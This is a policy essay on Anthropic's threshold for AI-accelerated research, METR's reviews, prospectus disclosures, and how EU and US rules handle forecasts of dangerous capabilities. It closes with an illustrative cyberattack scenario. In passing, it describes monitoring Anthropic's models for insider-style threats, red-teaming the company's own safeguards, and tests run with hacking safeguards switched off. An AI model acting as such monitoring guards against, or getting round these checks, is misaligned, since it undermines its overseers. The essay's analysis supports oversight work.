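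### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubling productivity

The April clarification greatly changed when Anthropic would cross the threshold. In the company's example, computing and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

If computing still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026) makes much the same calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, then asks how much faster the researchers must be working. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes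 nine times as much labor.

The table applies this model to the company's example, holding the computing for experiments constant.

| Researchers work faster by | Algorithms improve faster by | Overall progress speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

The wording of version 3.0 allowed the productivity reading, under which Anthropic would have met its threshold once AI doubled its researchers' output, when overall progress had sped up by only about 20 percent. Under the reading Anthropic chose, researchers may have to work nine times as fast. Cotra estimates around ten times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report, although people are poor judges of their own productivity. The square-root relationship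 is an assumption, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. But a regulator who wrote "twice as fast" without specifying what should double could misjudge the automation needed to meet the rule by a factor of four or more.

### The August report and its private version

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. When METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about automated research, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration well before AI could do all the research.

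That possibility was the main issue by August 14, when Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026). The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products.

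*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a company's report on how much AI had sped up its research. The public version described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling, while the private version was less definite. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

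Although 1.97 is less than 2, the measurement was far too uncertain for the difference to matter, and readers of the public report could not tell how close the company was. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. The loss of one sentence about uncertainty, on the point that decided whether the threshold applied, was a bigger problem than general secrecy.

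METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models of July 15, the date Anthropic's report covers, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR means the acceleration threshold itself, and presumably calls it an early warning because a doubled pace is dangerous mainly for what it leads to. The finding was fairly weak, since most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

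### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR released a separate, broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is the source of the doubled pace that led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the study. Between mid-August and late October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

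The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is treated as a range of probable values, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 40 percent. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Even with eleven weeks of access, the best available measurement is not precise enough for a rule that depends on whether the rate of progress has doubled.

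When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A regulator would want to know which is right, because if the earlier scores were too low, some of the measured acceleration was not real.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased internal models rule that out. An outside regulator with only public scores would therefore have missed much of the evidence for a change in trend.

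AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other factors had probably influenced its beginnings in late 2025. This uncertainty about the cause matters little for the policy, which requires only that automation be a plausible and substantial cause.

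Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study and speaks only for herself, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Her conclusion does not contradict the July verdict, since METR had three more months of data by then.

Readers could check only part of the argument. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that might speed up its competitors. This is a fair concern, because evidence about what speeds up AI research could help competitors speed up their own. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which of METR's conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. It also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might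 not have settled the matter. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the unredacted report, so that it can check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a company to describe its risks to investors. It filed three versions of its prospectus in about two weeks, and Zinner traces how the passage about acceleration changed between them.

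| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| November 2 | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the November 2 version, in which Anthropic cites internal estimates and expectations for future models. Eight days later, the company attributed its determination to its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not to observations of its current ones. It also dropped a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner could find no separate announcement, so anyone who did not follow securities filings might have missed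 one of the most important safety decisions the company has made.

Anthropic did not explain what had changed in those eight days. METR's assessment came out in between, but Anthropic had supplied the data for it and would have known most of the contents. In the filing, Anthropic also did not identify the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them, or give a date.

### How one model could fall short of a threshold the company had met

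On November 9, the day before the determination, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers.

The two statements are compatible because they concern different questions. Pace is the change in scores across several models over time, so it cannot be measured from one model alone. Suppose a new model scores 174 on an index. If the best model a year earlier scored 160, the pace has been ordinary, but if it scored 146, the pace has doubled. Testing the new model more thoroughly would not show which is true. Even exact knowledge of the past pace would not have been enough for Anthropic's determination, which also relied on models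 that it had not yet released or perhaps even trained.

This separation makes the rule harder to enforce. Developers usually make release decisions and publish system cards one model at a time. A company could truthfully report for every release that the model did not meet the threshold, even if the series as a whole went well past it.

### What the determination changed

The determination did not require Anthropic to stop training or withdraw any model. Two days later, the company had said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow.

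At this threshold the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's own commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. Under the current policy, the plan is to:

- fund ambitious research into protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers
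- keep and analyze records of all critical AI development work, so that it can spot threats from employees or from the models themselves
- assess systematically how Claude behaves, partly by examining its internal workings
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish risk reports on the results, with outside review.

Some of this work began long before the determination. Anthropic announced in April that it had launched the security research projects, and METR was already reviewing its reports. A developer that takes projected capabilities seriously should start early, but the early start also means that the determination added little. Anthropic calls the Roadmap's contents public goals rather than hard commitments, and the policy sets no deadline by which the company's model weights must withstand a given attacker.

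The industry recommendations are much stricter. A developer would have to make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state could not cause catastrophe with its models or with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security around the fourth of the research organization RAND's five security levels. The developer's own employees, including the chief executive, would also have to be unable to misuse the models. Anthropic recommends these measures but does not promise to adopt them alone.

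Outside review is the clearest requirement that the threshold can trigger. Anthropic must obtain a review when a risk report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. However, a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. The November determination concerned the company's pace and expectations, and Anthropic had said the day before that its newest model did not qualify. On a strict reading, the company might have met the threshold without having any model that triggers the review. It would be strange for Anthropic to rely on this gap, given how much access it has already allowed METR, but a regulator copying the policy should close it.

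The same term governs the cases in which Anthropic promises to delay development. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Such evidence about competitors is hard to obtain while OpenAI's best model roughly ties Anthropic's on the Epoch index. Anthropic will also delay if all competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. One careless or secretive competitor is enough to remove this second commitment. If there are five competitors, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of providing convincing evidence of strong measures, the chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

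### Acting on a forecast

The argument for a threshold that counts expected progress is that waiting to observe the progress takes too long. If the rate of progress doubles today, it still takes a year to produce what would have been two years' worth of gains at the old rate, and researchers do the work behind a model months before anyone can test it. A developer that needs a year of scores to confirm the doubling and then nine months to protect its weights would finish 21 months after the acceleration began. A developer that forecast the doubling three months in advance and started work immediately would finish six months after the acceleration began.

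Anthropic's admission that it noticed an acceleration only afterward supports this argument. So does the November report by Kinniment and colleagues that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A rule that waits for clear observations will respond more slowly as models reach the maximum score on more tests, just when they are improving fastest.

The main objection is that the company judges its own forecast. Outsiders could examine the disputed acceleration in the August report because it already showed in the data. But METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material it could not describe because of the redactions. The public knows that Anthropic expects progress to double but has almost no evidence for judging that forecast.

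A company may have financial reasons to err in either direction. Anthropic has about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo. A forecast that obliged it to slow down would therefore be very expensive. But investors may welcome news that AI is speeding up a company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making this kind of self-improvement the core of the business plan. In November, Anthropic had little to lose by declaring the threshold met, because so few duties followed. That it did so is weak evidence that a developer would do the same if it then had to pause for nine months.

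The policy also leaves "expect" undefined, with no probability or time limit. A company that was sure AI would double the pace of research by 2040 could have met the threshold years ago, while one that wanted to avoid the threshold could insist on near certainty about the next model. A different verb alone would have changed the date the threshold was met by months.

| Standard for a doubled pace | When Anthropic met it, going by its own statements |
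|---|---|
| Plausible | By August 2026, in the private report |
| Expected | November 10, 2026 |
| Observed in current models | Not by November 10, 2026 |

An expected threshold uses the baseline path, because it applies when the developer thinks the ability will probably arrive. A stress scenario would use the severe path and require preparation for a doubling that was only plausible. The difference in this case was about three months, a third of the nine months that weight protection takes in the earlier example. Requiring only plausibility seems clearly better for cheap safeguards, but it would be hard to defend for a pause, because some severe path is nearly always plausible.

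A regulator could keep the speed of an expected threshold while relying less on the company's word. The rule might apply once anyone on a short list gives at least a 25 percent chance that progress will double within nine months, or however long the safeguard takes to put in place. The list would include the developer and an outside evaluator with the same data. The evaluator could publish its probability without the confidential evidence, much as METR published its main conclusions. Both would record their forecasts in advance, so that after a few rounds the regulator could see whether the developer's were consistently lower. This would make it harder for a company to keep erring in its own favor. It would not make the forecasts accurate, and confidence in everyone's forecasts suffered in 2026.

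### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied thresholds directly to stopping. In the 2024 version, the company reaffirmed its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under the 2025 version, it could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced these commitments with the Roadmap, the risk reports and the conditional promises about competitors.

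Anthropic explained the change mainly as a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue. That experience gives regulators another reason to specify results instead of methods.

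In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee anticipated that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset people. The employee replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a good defense against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means the policy was always a weaker restraint than it looked, which is less comforting to anyone who had relied on it.

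Critics can also object that every developer can make the same argument. If each considers itself more careful than the rest, each has a reason to continue, and nobody stops. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that Anthropic will slow the most advanced AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Critics may also be suspicious of the timing, because a commitment to pause places no burden on a developer while dangerous models are far away, and Anthropic withdrew this one less than nine months before announcing that it had met the research threshold.

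The collective action argument is strongest for long pauses and weaker for other safeguards. If one of two companies with equally capable models pauses, the public is still exposed to the other's model. Protecting weights does not make a company fall behind the way a pause does, although thieves may steal an equally good model from a company that guards it less well. Anthropic could have kept a firm deadline for security while giving up the promise to pause, and its collective action argument does not explain why it made both conditional.

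Anthropic remains free to pause, and its policy has stated this explicitly since April. In version 3.4, the company promises to "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment applies. It looks to third parties to make such a promise binding, and thinks the best arrangement would be for them to govern all the leading developers, deciding which must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough.

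## What laws require about models not yet built

Anthropic can choose what "expect" means in its own safety policy, but a law could define the term for every developer. So far, most laws and government programs apply only once a model exists or a company has started training it. The main exception is Europe's official code of practice, which requires developers who sign it to estimate when their models will become more dangerous.

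### Europe's required forecast

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives those companies a voluntary way to show they comply. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

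Under the Code, a developer divides each major risk into tiers of model capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached. For hacking, a developer might define tier 1 as helping a novice, tier 2 as breaking into a small company's network and tier 3 as breaking into a well-defended one. If its best model is at tier 2, it has to do three things:

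- describe in general terms the safeguards it would need at tier 3
- estimate when it will have a model above tier 2
- justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework based mainly on the Code, with a section for these estimates.

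When a developer reviews its framework each year, it must also consider how it expects to build and use models over the next 12 months. It must base its choice of which kinds of thief to defend against on its models' expected capabilities as well as their current ones. For each model, it also gives the EU's AI Office a report on how more advanced models may differ and what new safeguards it plans for them. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for the model's safety would no longer hold, which is close to a reverse stress test.

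These provisions go further than any American law, but they do not amount to a stress scenario. A developer that gives a probability distribution has described a severe path, since the early end shows how soon tier 3 might plausibly arrive. But the developer does not have to prepare for that date. It must act ahead of time only when it is "reasonably foreseeable" that a model's risks will "soon" be unacceptable, and the Code does not define "soon".

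The forecasting provision also does not require developers to state lead times, meaning how long their safeguards will take to build. Suppose a developer expects to reach tier 3 in ten months. If the safeguards take nine months to build, it has a month to spare, but if they take eighteen, it should have started eight months ago. The AI Office could not tell from the forecast which was true. Requiring a lead time beside each estimate would be a small change and probably the most useful one the EU could make to this part of the Code.

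### What happens when the estimate is wrong

A developer does not break the Code just because its estimate turns out to be wrong. The Code's introduction describes information about future developments as "subject to change". If the developer has reason to think its framework is no longer adequate, for instance because a model has gained new abilities, it has to reassess the framework and update it as appropriate.

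A wrong estimate can still disrupt a developer's plans. Suppose that in January a developer expects to reach tier 3 in October and starts nine months of work on protecting its weights, but the model arrives in June. Under the Code, the developer may continue to develop, use or sell a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it cannot do so without the new protection, it has to stop work on the model or restrict it for four months, until the protection is ready. This gives the developer a good reason to forecast carefully and start early.

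However, the developer defines the tiers and judges what risk is acceptable. It may also prefer a late estimate to an early one, because an early date could oblige it to act at once. The AI Office can counter this to some extent, because developers must include a safety margin that allows for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The Office could argue that a company whose last three estimates were all too late needs a wider margin. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but for breaches of the Act rather than for poor forecasts.

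Outsiders will find it hard to check a developer's forecasts, because the AI Office sees the full framework but the developer has to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. The developer can leave out sensitive commercial information, which could well include the expected date of its next big advance. The experts who led the drafting doubted that the Office could do the job alone. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that "it is nobody's job" at the Office to follow the most advanced AI development and consider what it means for the Office's work. They recommended a foresight unit and about 100 staff for AI safety.

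### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers some companies before they have a finished model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model with the intention of using that much computing, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

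The main duties still concern models that exist. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, including thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It must also report on each new model by the time of release and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally. None of these duties requires it to estimate what its next model will be able to do.

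This was partly deliberate. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the law "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. The legislature recognized that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, but concluded that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." Beginning in January 2027, a state department will recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them.

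New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and copies most of California's definitions and duties. Unlike California's law, it requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model in the state. According to the text from the New York State Senate, the statement must list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to describe what the future model may do.

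New York could require more later. The state assigned its law to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, and a new office there can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's agency has no such broad power. The New York office could perhaps use its power to require forecasts like Europe's, with lead times added. The law firm also warns that both states' laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge.

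Both states already have an indirect way to enforce preparation for future models, because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. If a developer's framework includes a threshold based on expected progress, as Anthropic's policy does, ignoring that threshold could break the law. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers also have a reason to promise little, because strict commitments in a framework expose them to more legal risk.

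The fines are also small. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that broke its framework to delay $100 million of security work would face a first fine of at most 1 percent of that amount, even if the state was certain to find out. Neither state penalizes a mistaken forecast if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

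### Federal tests and the White House Accord

The federal government tests models for hacking ability, but only if developers agree. In an executive order on June 2, 2026, President Trump gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). Developers may then give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory license.

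*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes tests of AI models before public release. Testing at that point is earlier than waiting for an incident, but the model already exists. Thirty days might be enough for banks to repair some of the software flaws that the model can exploit, but it is far too short for the nine months of weight protection in the earlier example.

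The agencies met their August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) later reported that it was still not public. Secrecy makes the test harder to game, but developers cannot prepare for a threshold they don't know unless the government tells them privately. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan also exempts lower-cost open models. A test with that exemption would miss the danger that free, downloadable models catch up with the best ones.

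The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

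These deadlines apply to the company, whatever models it has or plans. They are unlikely to become outdated, because a developer will need auditors however its next model works, but a company could meet both without preparing for any particular danger. The Accord could do more about future models than either state law if the January standards require auditors to compare each developer's forecasts with its lead times, but it will do much less if they cover only ordinary record-keeping.

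| Measure | Status | What the main duties depend on |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Current models, plus a required forecast |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Current models, though coverage can begin with a planned one |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Current models, plus registration before development |
| US hacking tests | Voluntary | A current model, before release |
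| White House Accord | Voluntary | The company, whatever its models |

### Proving that a catastrophe is imminent

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

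Much would depend on the meaning of "imminent". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about who should pay to clean up contaminated soil, the Supreme Court interpreted a law covering waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment". The Court concluded that the threat must exist now, although the harm may come later. This is a reasonable starting point for reading an AI law, though judges might interpret the word differently there, especially if the law defined it.

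On that reading, the government could sometimes act against a finished model before anyone had misused it. If tests showed that the model could shut down power grids and the developer had left its weights poorly protected, the threat would already exist. A model halfway through training would be a harder case. The government could test the unfinished version and project how much it would improve by the end of training, but a judge might prefer to wait for the finished model. A model planned for next year would almost certainly fall outside the law, since it poses no present threat and there is nothing yet to block.

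A projection could therefore support a case against an existing model but is unlikely to be enough on its own. The burden of proof adds to the difficulty, because in most civil cases the side that brings the case has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. The government would have to prove that the risk exists, not that a catastrophe is more likely than not, and a judge might well accept a 10 percent chance of thousands of deaths as a catastrophic risk. But if the government's expert put the chance at 30 percent and the developer's expert put it at 2 percent, the judge might find neither figure proven, and the developer would win. The developer's lawyers could also question the forecaster's record, and the misses of 2026 would give them plenty of examples.

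There is a good case for such a strict test when the government wants to block a model. A block can deprive millions of people of a useful product, and officials could use the power to punish a company they dislike. Requiring them to convince a judge is a sensible protection against such abuse.

The same test would work poorly for orders to prepare, because safeguards with long lead times cannot wait until the danger is imminent. A bill could require proof of imminent danger to block a model, but only a plausible path to severe harm to order that security work begin. The government's encryption deadlines avoided this problem because federal agencies were mostly setting dates for their own systems, so nobody had to prove in court that a quantum computer was about to appear.

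### How judges review an agency's predictions

Congress could instead authorize an agency to write rules based on projected capabilities. Developers would then probably challenge a rule after the agency issued it, and the government would have an easier case to defend. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". They usually ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a sensible explanation, not whether its prediction was correct.

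In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this standard to a facility that nobody had built. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider the environmental effects of waste from new nuclear plants. It told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of certain wastes would have no significant effect, so storage would not count against any particular plant. The country had no permanent storage site for this waste and still hadn't opened one forty years later. An environmental group argued that the Commission could not just assume that such a site would never leak.

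A lower court agreed with the group, but the Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent. The Commission had openly discussed the uncertainties and used the assumption only for a limited purpose. It had also been cautious elsewhere, for example by assuming that all the gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed. The Court held that judges should be "at their most deferential" because the agency was making predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

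An AI regulator could learn from this how to defend a severe path that reaches an index score of 202. The regulator should explain why it chose double the usual pace, publish the evidence for slower as well as faster progress, and state how it will use the figure. Using the projection to require developers to start security work would be easier to defend than using it to ban models, because less would depend on an uncertain number.

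The decision would not help a regulator whose statute did not let it act on forecasts. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have to decide what a statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. Congress would therefore be wise to mention projected capabilities explicitly. Developers could also challenge the agency's procedure by arguing, as the banks did when they sued the Federal Reserve, that a scenario is in effect a binding rule and needs public comment.

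Deference can work against safety. The Commission's assumption made it easier to license nuclear plants, and judges would defer equally to an AI regulator that predicted slow progress and required very little. Court review is also slow. If a case takes two years and AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, those horizons will have grown about a hundredfold by the decision. Judges normally consider the evidence the agency had when it wrote the rule, so they could uphold a scenario that had been out of date for most of the case.

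### Broad principles or detailed rules

A law for models of unknown design could state a broad principle, such as "have adequate safeguards ready in time", or it could specify scores, dates and tests. The principle would still apply if the technology changed, but developers might not know what it required of them. When New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The state amended the law within months.

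Courts often clarify vague rules by deciding many cases. A duty to drive with reasonable care is workable because judges have seen many thousands of crashes. They have seen few AI disasters, and a rule that becomes clear only after several catastrophes isn't much use. The European Code depends heavily on the word "appropriate", which it defines partly by best practice among developers. If every developer prepares too late, each can argue that it acted appropriately.

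Detailed rules give developers clear notice, but the details go out of date. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two states. The leaders of the drafting team wrote their chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and to review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases.

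Even so, a computing threshold, unlike a capability threshold, lets a developer know before training begins whether the law will apply, because the developer decides in advance how much computing to use. Computing is a crude measure of danger, but it is better suited to deciding whom a law covers than what safeguards they need.

Lawmakers could put the principle for safeguards in the statute and leave the figures to the agency. The statute might require developers to have safeguards ready before they train a model that needs them, with readiness judged against a severe path that the agency publishes every year. The agency's schedule would list, for each safeguard, the index score, the date and the test it must pass. If a new kind of model made the index meaningless, the schedule would no longer work, but developers would still have to have the necessary safeguards ready before training.

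The two parts should also carry different penalties. The agency can fairly fine a developer that misses a published date. But if a developer has met every figure in the schedule and is unprepared for something the schedule left out, it has had no clear warning, so the agency should first order it to fix the problem and fine it only if it refuses.

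## A worked scenario for AI-enabled cyberattacks

An agency that had to publish such a schedule would first need a scenario on which to base the figures. The draft below is an illustration, and no regulator has issued it. The starting score and past trend are real, but the dangerous level, lead times and developer are invented.

### An official account to start from

A severe narrative seems more plausible if it extends something that is already happening. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on computer security, published a suitable account, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on November 24, 2026. The agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were taking software meant for testing a company's defenses and running it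 with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, but AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent.

The NCSC also said that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that the attacks were "noisy", so defenders could easily detect them. It warned that future tools might be stealthier, and the draft's narrative assumes they will be.

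Even an official account can be out of date within weeks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials warned on November 3 of an unprecedented rise in incidents but said experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a rise that had begun in September. A regulator should therefore date its narrative and cite the account it relies on.

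### The draft

| Field | Draft text (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| Narrative | Criminals who already use AI agents against poorly defended networks obtain a much stronger model, by stealing its weights or buying resold accounts. It can break into well-defended networks without alerting the security staff. Within weeks, attacks disrupt hospitals, power companies and their suppliers. |
| Capability variable | The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by the November 2026 scoring method, of any model that a covered developer has trained, released or not. The dangerous level is 190. |
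| Starting date | November 30, 2026, at a score of 174 |
| Baseline path | 14 points a year, reaching 181 in May 2027 and 190 in January 2028 |
| Severe path | 28 points a year, reaching 188 in May 2027 and 190 in June 2027 |
| Horizon | 18 months, to May 31, 2028 |
| What a developer must show | That it can finish three safeguards before the severe path reaches 190: identity checks on customers, monitoring that catches 90 of 100 disguised attempts at misuse, and protection of its weights against a well-funded criminal group. It must give a lead time for each, with evidence. |
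| Consequence of a shortfall | The developer starts work at once and files a plan within 30 days to close the gap. Until all three safeguards are ready, it may not train any model past a score of 185. |
| Public parts | This table and the number of developers that fall short. The regulator withholds their names until they close the gap, along with the scores of unreleased models and the attacks it uses in tests. |
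| Expiry date | November 30, 2027, after a review in May. The requirements stay in force until a new scenario replaces them. |

As before, one path follows the recent trend and the other follows double the trend. The horizon is long enough for both paths to reach 190 and for a developer to finish nine months of work started at the May review. The draft covers only developers because the Bank of England's 2027 exercise will test how financial firms cope with AI-enabled cyberattacks.

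The regulator withholds the names because publishing them would show thieves whose weights are easiest to steal. Withholding them also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. An outside evaluator could help by stating publicly whether its conclusions depend on anything withheld, as METR did at Anthropic.

The scoring method needs a date because Epoch changed it in November. Barry explains why in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The change moved the stronger models' scores by only about one point on average (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but one point is nearly four weeks of progress on the baseline path. A later revision could therefore turn a narrow pass into a failure without any change in the models.

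### Why the dangerous level is 190

A skeptic might say that models have already passed the dangerous level. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. The hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The median cost of a successful run with the newer model was $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

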